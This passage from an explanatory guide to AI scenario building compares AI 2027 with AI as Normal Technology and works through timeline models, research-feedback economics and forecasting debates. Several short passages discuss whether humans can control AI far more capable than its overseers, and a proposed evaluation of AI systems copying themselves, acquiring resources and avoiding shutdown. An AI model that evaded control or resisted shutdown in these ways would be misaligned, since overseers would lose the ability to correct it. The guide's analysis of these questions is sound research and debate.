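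The causal story in *AI 2027* depends on adoption only by AI companies, governments and armed forces, so slow adoption in hospitals would do little to undermine it. Rapid advances in capabilities would likewise do little to undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they predict slow effects even then. They write that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view. Evidence can distinguish the two accounts only where both make definite predictions, for example about how much the economy would change in the years after AI companies had automated most of their own research.

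### Control

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control advanced AI without first solving *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Auditors would test systems before release, operators would monitor them in use, and security engineers would give each system only the access it needs. To stop AI-written scam emails, for example, engineers would improve email filters and browsers instead of relying on models to refuse to write suspicious emails, because those models would also refuse to write some honest ones.

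The AI Futures Project accepts that control can work for systems near human level. In *AI 2027*, a mediocre control system gives humanity more time. But the group expects such measures to fail against systems far more capable than their overseers. It compares the problem to that of an intelligence agency, which cannot rely on computer security alone because its own staff may be working for the enemy. The group concedes that control might work indefinitely if AI never became much more capable than Narayanan and Kapoor describe. For the group, the dispute about control therefore mostly follows from the dispute about capabilities.

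The teams also disagree about probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero, and they contrast it with nuclear war. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. A quarter of forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. This disagreement weakens the contrast, although both sides agree that the AI risk is harder to estimate.

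In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that there is no reason evolution would have put human ability at the highest possible level. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their guide that they meant people with their tools, including AI, not unaided human biology. That makes the prediction harder to test, because both teams in a contest may be using AI. An organiser would have to agree beforehand with both sides of the debate on which tools the human team may use.

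### The joint article

At a two-day workshop in July 2025, members of the AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology teams looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist, then drafted an article from his conversations with them, and the others rewrote it until it represented their views. The resulting article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, November 2025), lists eleven points of agreement.

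Several points of agreement concern *strong AGI*, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, as well as top humans but faster and cheaper. Both sides agree that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world in early 2029 will look much as it did when they wrote. At the time of writing, Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035, so their side only narrowly agreed that it would probably not arrive before 2029.

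The other dated statements commit the authors to less, because they describe only what is possible or unsurprising and so rule nothing out. The authors think it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI will outscore the best humans on every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They also say none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They do firmly expect AI to beat most existing benchmarks within a few years, but they disagree about what that would show. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, whatever the benchmark scores.

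Predictions that both teams share cannot distinguish their worldviews. If strong AGI arrived in 2028, for example, both teams would have been wrong. A conditional statement in the article is more useful because it gives the normal technology view a stated way to fail, with a deadline. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. However, they have also argued that people may not be able to tell, even afterwards, whether anyone has built AGI. The condition therefore needs a resolution rule that both sides accept in advance. The teams said they were still working on measures that would distinguish their two futures.

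They agreed more easily about policy. All of them want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government, and none would let current AI control critical systems. They also agree that rapid, secret gains in AI capability would be dangerous, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt they will happen. A government could adopt these policies without deciding which worldview is right.

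### Is there a middle ground?

Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that it is surprisingly hard to find a position between the two works. Each presents a coherent worldview with its own account of cause and effect, and combining the two risks contradiction. If they are right, dialectical scenario building will rarely produce a synthesis on this subject.

Their claim can be checked by treating the premises as separate yes-or-no questions. Three such questions are whether automated research will quickly produce far more capable AI, whether advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy, and whether people can control it without solving alignment. Kokotajlo's team answers yes to the first and no to the other two, while Narayanan and Kapoor answer the reverse. The questions allow eight combinations of answers, including six that neither group holds.

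At least three of the six make sense as scenarios. In one (yes, yes, no), AI companies make rapid progress internally while the economy hardly changes, and control fails. Sarma and colleagues note that some people find rapid progress with slow diffusion especially worrying, because outsiders would see little of the progress. In another (no, no, yes), capabilities improve slowly but businesses adopt each improvement at once, and ordinary oversight is enough. A third (yes, yes, yes) is close to a position Narayanan and Kapoor defend, since they say their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. They also say their economic and safety arguments overlap little, so a reader can accept one set without the other.

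Intermediate positions exist, but they need an argument. Kokotajlo's team would object to any position that combines far more capable AI with slow diffusion, because it expects such AI to overcome the obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. Someone who takes such a position has to explain what would stop the AI from doing this. A company might refuse to release its best systems, or voters might block their use, and each explanation starts a different scenario.

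### RAND's archetypes and cruxes

The two teams do not cover the whole range of expert opinion. In the RAND review, Sarma and colleagues sort that range into three archetypes, one of which has a nearer and a more sceptical end.

| Archetype | Capability | Takeoff | Diffusion | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Current designs suffice, with small improvements | AI research by AI compresses it | Probably rapid | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
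| Paradigm shift advocate, nearer end | Progress needs some new designs | Gradual | Uncertain | AGI in the mid-2030s or 2040s |
| Paradigm shift advocate, sceptical end | Deep learning will hit fundamental limits | Too early to ask | Not specified | AGI in the 2050s or later |
| Economic sceptic | May advance fast | May happen in laboratories without changing the economy | Slow | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

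*AI 2027* is their example of scaling maximalism, and they cite Narayanan and Kapoor for economic scepticism. Neither represents the paradigm shift advocates, such as Yann LeCun, who argues that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because they have no internal model of the world. The scheme also shows that some views that seem to conflict are compatible. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

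Sarma and colleagues trace the positions to three cruxes. The *capability* crux is whether larger versions of current designs will be enough for AGI. They suggest watching whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train improve on truly unfamiliar problems and not only on benchmarks. The *takeoff* crux is how quickly AI will improve after it reaches human level. They suggest tracking how much AI research is automated, but caution that research may need growing automation just to keep up its present pace.

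The *diffusion* crux is how quickly advanced AI would change the economy, and the evidence is mixed. Consultants who used GPT-4 did better work on tasks within its abilities and worse work on tasks beyond them. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Sarma and colleagues concede that this crux may not be resolved gradually. Quick uptake with little effect on national statistics would be expected whether AI will never matter much or is in the early years of a transformation like electrification.

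All three cruxes concern how far and how fast things will go. None concerns control, though the two teams wrote about it at length. Takeoff is not a crux for everyone, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that self-improvement matters to Alexander's argument but not to theirs. Language models wrote most of the RAND text under the direction of researchers, who checked and revised it. Kokotajlo and Narayanan were among those who gave feedback, which makes a serious misreading of either less likely, but the acknowledgements do not mention LeCun.

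### Whether structured disagreement helps

Researchers first tested the dialectical method on business decisions. *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) compared three methods in a laboratory. Some groups used the dialectical method and debated opposed plans. Others used devil's advocacy, in which critics attack a plan without proposing their own, and the rest talked until they reached consensus. Both the dialectical method and devil's advocacy led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and the dialectical groups brought out the best assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their group's decision more readily.

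*Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) is a meta-analysis of such experiments. It found that devil's advocacy did better than unchallenged expert advice, while the results for dialectical inquiry were less conclusive. A good critic may therefore provide much of the benefit with less work. Scenario builders still have a reason to prefer dialectical inquiry, because a critique of *AI 2027* alone doesn't give a government a second future to prepare for. The experiments didn't test whether debate makes forecasts about the distant future more accurate.

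The Forecasting Research Institute tried something closer to that in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and rewarded them for persuading one another. At the end, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. Convergence Analysis, a research group, quotes the organisers as being puzzled that months of debate and millions of words had not led the two groups to agree. Sarma and colleagues take the result as a sign that skill at short-term forecasting may not transfer to unprecedented events.

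The institute followed this with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the results. The 11 concerned participants gave a median probability of 20% for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the 11 sceptics gave 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. Their medians were much closer for a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, at 40% and 30%, so much of the dispute was about timing.

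The participants also searched for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The organisers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty.

An invented example shows why good cruxes are scarce. Suppose that Ana puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and Ben puts it at 0.2%, a gap of 19.8 points. They consider whether AI will pass a certain test of dangerous abilities by 2030. Ana thinks a pass is 50% likely, and would move to 26% after a pass and 14% after a fail. Ben thinks it 10% likely, and would move to 1.1% or 0.1%. These figures are consistent, because each person's average over the two results equals their present estimate:

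Ana: 0.5 × 26 + 0.5 × 14 = 20

Ben: 0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.2

A fail would shrink the gap to 13.9 points, but a pass would widen it to 24.9, even though both would be more worried than before. Ben therefore expects an average gap of 15.0 points, and Ana expects 19.4. The question matters to both, but only Ben expects the answer to narrow the gap much.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) looked for the sources of disagreement without bringing anyone together. It used several language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. The models broke each argument into premises about current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values, and filled in premises the speaker had left unstated. The study then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, causal claims made up 40% of the basic disagreements and forecasts 26%. Current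 facts made up only 19%, about half what their share of the premises would predict. On jobs, forecasts made up 48%.

In the arguments about AI companions, by contrast, only about a quarter of the pairs of optimists and pessimists contradicted each other, and they argued more about what counts as a real relationship. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them. However, the study covers only the guests of a single podcast, and speakers may not hold the premises that a model supplies for them.

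The small role of current facts seems to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that the two camps disagree even about things anyone can observe, such as how fast AI is spreading. The teams' responses to the 40% survey may explain how both can be true. Nobody disputed the number, but the teams drew opposite conclusions from it because they disagreed about whether hours of use measure influence.

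AI can also take part in the debate. The World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025) reports that 60% to 69% of surveyed foresight practitioners used AI for early research, such as summarising data, and encourages them to use it as a sparring partner too. *Futures' Fingerprints*, by Klöckner, Rudzinska and colleagues (2025), introduced a shared digital canvas on which a group assesses scenarios together. *Dialectical AI in Foresight* reports a trial of an extended version with an international group of students, in which an AI system gave each participant personal feedback to argue with. The students agreed sooner on how likely the scenarios were and better understood how to think about the future. Faster agreement may not be a benefit here, because if every student argues with the same model, the group may converge on the model's opinion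 and the scenarios will lose the disagreement that the method needs.

### How the method goes wrong

A scenario builder who describes the opposing view badly will defeat it easily. The usual sign of a bad description is that the people who hold the view don't recognise it as theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor complained of this when Alexander answered their claim about human ability with an argument about evolution. Kokotajlo's team also had to guess when its opponents expected transformative AI. It openly guessed 50 to 100 years, based on the opponents' comparison with the gap between industrialisation and electrification. The best remedy is to let each side correct the description of its own view, as both teams did in the joint article.

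Opponents can also share a premise that neither examines. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kokotajlo's team that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. People disagree about whether a popular and effective AI companion might still leave its users worse off, but someone looking only at the two teams' disagreements would miss that question. Narayanan and Kapoor mention harm from companions in their guide, but it plays no part in their dispute with Kokotajlo.

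Shared premises about history are harder to notice. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disagreement about whether AI will transform society comes largely from beliefs about how technology develops over long periods, and less from technical knowledge. Both teams rely on past patterns, one on accelerating trends and the other on the slow spread of electricity. Such patterns can mislead. Fisher and Severini cite the historian Henry Adams, who used the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A scenario builder can look for these premises by asking each side which historical cases it would count as evidence against its own view.

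A well-known pair of opponents may draw attention away from a third view. LeCun's doubts about language models had no place in the exchange between the two teams. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, object to authors who write about AGI as a magical solvent that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. A scenario builder who took this objection seriously might start from the institutions and ask which would use AI to gain power over the others. A critic who rejects both sides for the same reason is one sign that the pair leaves out a third view.

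The last common failure is a synthesis that only takes the midpoint between two views. Larsen's median for strong AGI is 2033, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep outperforming AI in many jobs for 50 years, a period that ends in 2075. The midpoint is 2054, but neither theory gives any reason to expect strong AGI in that year. A scenario in which it arrives then would need its own explanation of what held AI back until 2054 and what removed the obstacle.

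## Deriving scenarios of AI capabilities from a theory

The dates in a deductive scenario follow from a theory of how AI improves and a set of starting values. Readers who reject a date can therefore say whether they object to the theory, the starting values or the arithmetic.

### The procedure

Suppose a team believes that AI progress depends on computing power. It first expresses the theory as a numerical rule that each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training adds 10 points to a test score. It then specifies that the score is 60 today and that the computing power used for training grows tenfold every two years. It also lists its auxiliary assumptions, for example that investors will keep paying for larger training runs and that chip factories can meet the demand for chips. Together, these imply that the score will reach 80 in four years.

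The team then varies the figures within the range the evidence allows. If a tenfold increase might take two to four years and add 5 to 10 points, the score could reach 80 in four to sixteen years. The team chooses one or more paths within this range and writes stories about them only after doing these calculations, because a team that wrote the story first would be tempted to adjust the figures until the dates fitted the plot.

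Extrapolating a trend looks similar but requires less understanding, because it assumes that whatever caused the trend will continue and doesn't identify the cause. The team could have plotted past scores by date and extended the line, without mentioning computing power. Both methods would give the same date as long as computing power kept growing at the same pace. But if a trade dispute suddenly halved the computing power available for training, the theory would imply a delay of about seven months, while the team couldn't work out the delay from the line.

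### A trend worked through

METR, which ran the 2025 trial with programmers, also estimates AI systems' *time horizons*. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which the company Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. A work-month is about 167 hours, and reaching it takes

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8 doublings.

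Time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, but closer to every four months in recent years. A scenario's forecasts depend heavily on which rate it uses.

| Target | Doublings from 12 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 15 months (May 2027) | 27 months (May 2028) |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 30 months (mid-2028) | 52 months (mid-2030) |

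An error in the starting value matters much less than the assumption that the doubling time stays constant. If the true horizon were 6 hours, each date would move by one doubling, or four to seven months. Nothing in the calculation supports a constant doubling time. The calculation also assumes that METR's tasks resemble real work, which some researchers dispute. And a company could not simply hand a month's work to a system that fails half the time, unless it had an easy way to detect the failures.

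Choosing between four months and seven requires a theory. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that the trend sped up because AI companies began rapidly expanding reinforcement learning in 2024, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes and failures. Companies cannot keep expanding it at that pace once it takes up most of the computing power they have for training, so he expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average. If growth stayed fast long after that point, that would be evidence against his explanation.

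Extending a trend far enough can also lead to absurd results. The AI Futures Project notes that the revenue of leading AI companies was about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year, which would take it to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The group gives this calculation some weight but admits that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. As a rule of thumb, it expects a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

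### A theory of research feedback

Most scenarios of very rapid progress rely on the theory that AI will speed up AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) analyses this theory using the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation.

Let A be software efficiency. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of a given ability. Let R be research input, which combines the work of people and AI systems with the computing power they use for experiments. Leaving out a constant that sets the units, the model is

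growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β).

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much additional research helps. Doubling R multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, which is less than 2 if λ is below 1, for example because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly progress becomes harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. Each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, so progress slows if research input stays the same.

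Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Replacing R with kA, where k is a constant, gives

growth rate of A = (kA)^λ × A^(−β) = k^λ × A^(λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If they are equal, A grows at a constant rate. If β is greater, growth slows even though AI does all the research. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this doesn't follow if the difficulty of finding ideas rises quickly enough.

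With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, each doubling of efficiency (A) takes 2^(−0.2) ≈ 0.87 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the formula gives infinite efficiency after about 46 months. Efficiency cannot become infinite, so the formula must stop working at some point, and a scenario builder who uses it needs a separate assumption about where. With the two values swapped, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last.

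### How strong the loop is now

Only the ratio of λ to β matters for this test, and past growth gives a rough estimate of it. Software efficiency has improved at a fairly steady rate while companies have greatly expanded their research. For the rate to stay steady, the benefit of additional research must have cancelled out the growing difficulty:

λ × growth rate of R = β × growth rate of A.

The ratio λ/β therefore equals the growth rate of A divided by that of R. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both A and R have tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1, the border between acceleration and slowdown. But the estimates of software progress they cite range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. With R still tripling, the ratio would be between about 0.4 and 2.1.

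AI doesn't yet do all the research, so R need not rise in proportion to A. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much more research input companies get from a more capable model. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. If λ/β is 1, progress accelerates by itself only if those 4.5 points more than double research input, which requires research input to rise by more than about 15% per point (ln 2 / 4.5 ≈ 0.15).

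Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close companies are to this threshold by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in 2025 it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. Anthropic later surveyed its engineers, who reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09), and Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but appears to be getting stronger.

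This conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of software progress. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year and nothing else changed, the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, and a true gain of 9% would exceed it. An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. If the first ten points made engineers only 30% more productive, each of the last six would have had to add about 20% to reach the fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues say that the gain per point is probably rising, and that their model doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

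Other inputs could slow the loop. If AI systems produce ideas faster than a company can test them, computing power for experiments limits progress. AI may also improve only some of the software. Suppose training a model has two stages that each cost $50 million, and AI can make only one cheaper. Even if that stage became free, the total cost would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI cannot improve accounts for most of the cost.

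They also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI might become very good at making AI software more efficient, where a computer can quickly check the result, and improve more slowly at everything else. A scenario that goes from faster AI research to superhuman ability in every field therefore needs an additional premise about how skills carry over from AI research to other fields.

AI companies could settle much of this by publishing data. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems as researchers. They would also like experiments that measure how much more research people get done with a better model.

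### Earlier models based on computing power

Early forecasters derived dates for human-level AI by comparing computers with the brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations the brain performs per second and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach around 2000 and predicted the late 2020s.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report estimated the computing power needed to train something like a human brain, allowed for improvements in software, and reached a median date of 2050. In 2023 Tom Davidson built a model that also included the effect of AI on AI research. It gave 2040, but with later data on computing power and software it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

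The AI Futures Project considers the record of this method surprisingly good, but Moravec's first predicted date was wrong, and Kurzweil's and Legg's have not yet arrived. The record does show that correcting a model's inputs can move its predicted date by a decade, even when its structure stays the same.

### The model behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* published a timelines model alongside its story in April 2025. The model forecasts when a leading company will have a *superhuman coder*, an AI system that can do all the coding work of the company's best engineers, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends METR's trend to a chosen time horizon, then moves the resulting date earlier to account for AI's help with research.

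The model started from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters disagreed about the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland chose ten years of work, and another forecaster chose a month and a half. They also gave substantial probability to two different curves. On the exponential curve, every doubling takes the same time. On the "superexponential" curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so the time needed for n doublings is

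4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

The table applies both curves to both targets, before any allowance for AI's help with research.

| Horizon needed | Doublings from 15 minutes | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work-months | 10.0 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 work-years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

The more demanding target adds 28 months on the exponential curve but only eight on the superexponential curve, because the latter reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months wherever it starts. Even from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds, it reaches ten years of work in just under 45 months. The choice of curve therefore matters much more to the forecast than the evidence about what AI can do today or the disagreement about what a superhuman coder must be able to do.

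### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model. It argued that the authors gave little reason for the superexponential curve and no uncertainty range for the 10% figure. Many other curves fit METR's past data about as well and give very different dates. The model also fitted the past badly when titotal ran it backwards. The critique concluded that people should not base life decisions on such a model. *The practical value of flawed models* reports that another reader of the code had already set the probability of superexponential growth to almost zero because the assumption looked suspicious.

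The AI Futures Project replied later that year in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. It admitted some errors and paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Correcting the problems the two had found and a few smaller ones moved the median date with Lifland's figures from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. One bug that titotal found, in how the model estimated AI's help with research, accounted for nine months of the shift in the median.

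The same bug had caused much of the poor fit to the past. After the correction, the superexponential curve fitted past time horizons much better and the exponential curve fitted them worse. The authors admitted that the improvement was luck, since they had not checked the fit before publishing. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* attributes much of the dispute to disagreement over how closely a model should match past data, and considers titotal's standard too strict in several places.

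The authors conceded that their original thinking about the curve was underdeveloped, but they now believe superexponential growth deserves more weight than the 45% they first gave it. They offer two main arguments. First, an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. Second, long tasks depend heavily on general skills such as planning and correcting mistakes, so a system that can do a 1,000-year task probably needs few new skills for a 2,000-year one.

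The argument from infinity shows only that growth must become faster than exponential at some point if AI ever surpasses people at tasks of every length. It gives no reason to think that the change has already begun or that each doubling takes 10% less time. Growth could stay exponential for ten years before that happens. The argument from planning skills is more relevant to present systems, and researchers could test it by checking whether success on tasks that take weeks predicts success on tasks that take months.

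The paper also defends using imperfect models. People deciding whether to go to law school, for example, have to assume something about when AGI will arrive, and a model at least makes that assumption visible. This is a good reason to publish a model, but readers can use its dates sensibly only if they know how much the dates depend on a disputed curve.

### The AI Futures Model

The project released a new three-stage model in December 2025. It calculates the growth of *effective compute*, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by software efficiency. It uses METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute would be needed to fully automate coding. In the model, a company's staff, its computing power for experiments and the help it gets from AI determine how quickly its software improves.

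In the first stage, AI takes over more and more of the coding until it can replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second, it improves at *research taste*, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from their results, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI does all the research and may reach superintelligence. In some simulations, AI goes from the end of the second stage to superintelligence in months, while in others progress stalls until more computing power becomes available.

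When both models use Lifland's median figures and assume superexponential growth, the predicted date for a superhuman coder moves from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference as follows.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI gives less help to research before full coding automation | 2 years |
| New estimates, mainly about the growth of time horizons | 1 year |
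| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | 1 year |

The largest change was partly theoretical. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. In effect, it left out the factor A^(−β), which accounts for progress becoming harder. But *AI 2027* explains that even a hundredfold increase in research speed would soon run into diminishing returns, so comparing the equations with the prose would have exposed the contradiction.

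The new model's dates still depend heavily on the shape of the time-horizon curve. With Kokotajlo's other figures unchanged, replacing the superexponential curve with an exponential one delays the predicted date of full coding automation by five years, to 2034. An exponential curve with the recent four-month doubling time gives 2030.

For the third stage, the model uses a test much like the comparison of λ and β to determine whether better research taste alone, with no additional computing power, would make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so taste alone does not produce runaway growth. But in 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time.

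The authors then adjust the results by judgement. Lifland moved his median for the arrival date from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. He also raised the probability of going from full coding automation to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. These are sensible reasons, but the adjusted figures are no longer what the theory implies. If they are wrong, the fault may lie in the model or in the adjustment, so later readers will need both the original and the adjusted figures to tell which.

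### A simpler model

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, objected to the complexity of the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. He said that changing the parameter that determines whether time horizons grow superexponentially could move the model's forecast for full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. His own model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has eight parameters and doesn't use time horizons.

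Kwa combines Jones's equation with a simple rule about automation. If AI can do a fraction f of research tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and their work goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating half the tasks doubles the speed, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. In his equations, f rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve that approaches but never reaches 100%. The median simulation still reaches 99% automation in 2032.

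This date depends most on β and on the software improvement needed to raise automation from 50% to 73%. It moves past 2036 only if both are unfavourable. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before then, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

His result shows that rapid automation doesn't require the loop to sustain itself. In his simulations, computing power and staff keep growing for reasons outside the loop, and software never grows faster than exponentially. Evidence that the loop is currently weak therefore doesn't refute a forecast of extensive automation in the early 2030s.

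However, Kwa based his model on the AI Futures Model and used educated guesses for its parameters, many of them taken from other models in the field, so the similar dates are not independent confirmation. He also thinks nobody could usefully test the model on data from before 2026, because AI automated very little research until 2025. This leaves little data for checking the automation equation, on which the forecast depends most.

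### Where derivations go wrong

A model with many parameters can fit almost any outcome if its authors adjust them afterwards. Revising a forecast when new evidence arrives is good practice, but a model that changes every few months may never be tested unless its authors keep each dated version and score it unchanged. The AI Futures Project has at least published its revisions, and says that changes to the model moved its forecast dates more than new evidence did. Kokotajlo also stated in advance what would change his mind. For example, he would expect AGI sooner if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if it at most doubled.

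Outsiders can find faults that authors miss, as titotal did. In the RAND review, Sarma and colleagues call for independent teams to routinely challenge the assumptions of influential models, vary their parameters and compare their predictions with events, as people do for climate and economic models.

Modellers can also choose a curve for the result it produces. In the AI Futures Model, the share of coding that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105% by default. A share above 100% has no literal meaning, but this ceiling guarantees that AI reaches full automation at some finite level of capability. Kwa calls the ceiling somewhat arbitrary. His own curve levels off at 100%, which guarantees that AI never automates everything. In both cases, the modeller decided before running any simulations whether full automation was possible. Such a choice needs a reason that doesn't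 depend on the result. Without one, the scenario builder should show the results for both curves.

Authors who turn a calculation into a story also add details that the theory behind it doesn't support. *AI 2027* derives its figures up to 2026 largely from trends in computing power, software and benchmark scores, and its authors say that what follows is much less predictable. A theory of research feedback can at most support claims such as that AI triples the pace of software progress in January 2027. It does not imply that China will steal an AI model the following month or that it will bring its AI researchers together at a nuclear power plant, and it does not determine what an AI system will want. Lifland recalled in his AXRP interview that the team had assigned a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals its fictional AI develops.

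Other events would fit the same theory. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, accepts the emphasis on self-improving AI and expects only slightly slower progress. But the researcher predicts a closer race between American companies and doubts that China would use up its spies on such an early theft.

The essay also criticises the story's method of imagining the most plausible next step each time, which leaves out most delays. Suppose a project has twelve steps, each with a 75% chance of taking two months and a 25% chance of taking eight, independently of the others. The most likely single story has no delays and ends after 24 months, but its probability is only 0.75¹² ≈ 0.03, and the median project takes 42 months. A scenario builder who wants a typical date should therefore take it from the simulations, then add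 delays to the story that would account for it.

Authors can mark whether each event in a scenario follows from the theory, is an auxiliary assumption, or is there only to make the story concrete. Readers of *AI 2027* would then know that if China never stole the model, this would count against the plot but not the theory of research feedback. It would count against the theory if software progress slowed down even though AI did most of the research at leading companies.

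## Deriving scenarios of social effects from a theory

A theory of AI progress implies at most what AI systems will be able to do. Suppose that by 2030 an AI system can read medical scans as well as a good radiologist. A public hospital with a long waiting list might keep all its doctors and use the system to see more patients. A private clinic might dismiss half of its doctors. In a country whose law requires a doctor to check and sign every report, little might change for years. Because the same capability could have such different effects, a scenario of those effects needs a second theory, about how hospitals, employers and lawmakers respond.

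Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions determine how quickly AI is adopted. Economists and social theorists have proposed other theories of this kind, and these theories lead to very different scenarios.

### Inserting AI into scenarios of society

*Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society* (Virmajoki and Laakkonen, 2024) proposes a "dual approach". A team writes several scenarios of the context in which people will use AI, which can be the whole world or a single organisation, and separately writes several scenarios of how AI may develop. It then "injects" the AI scenarios into the contexts and works out what would happen in each combination. The team can build the contexts with any method that produces several different ones.

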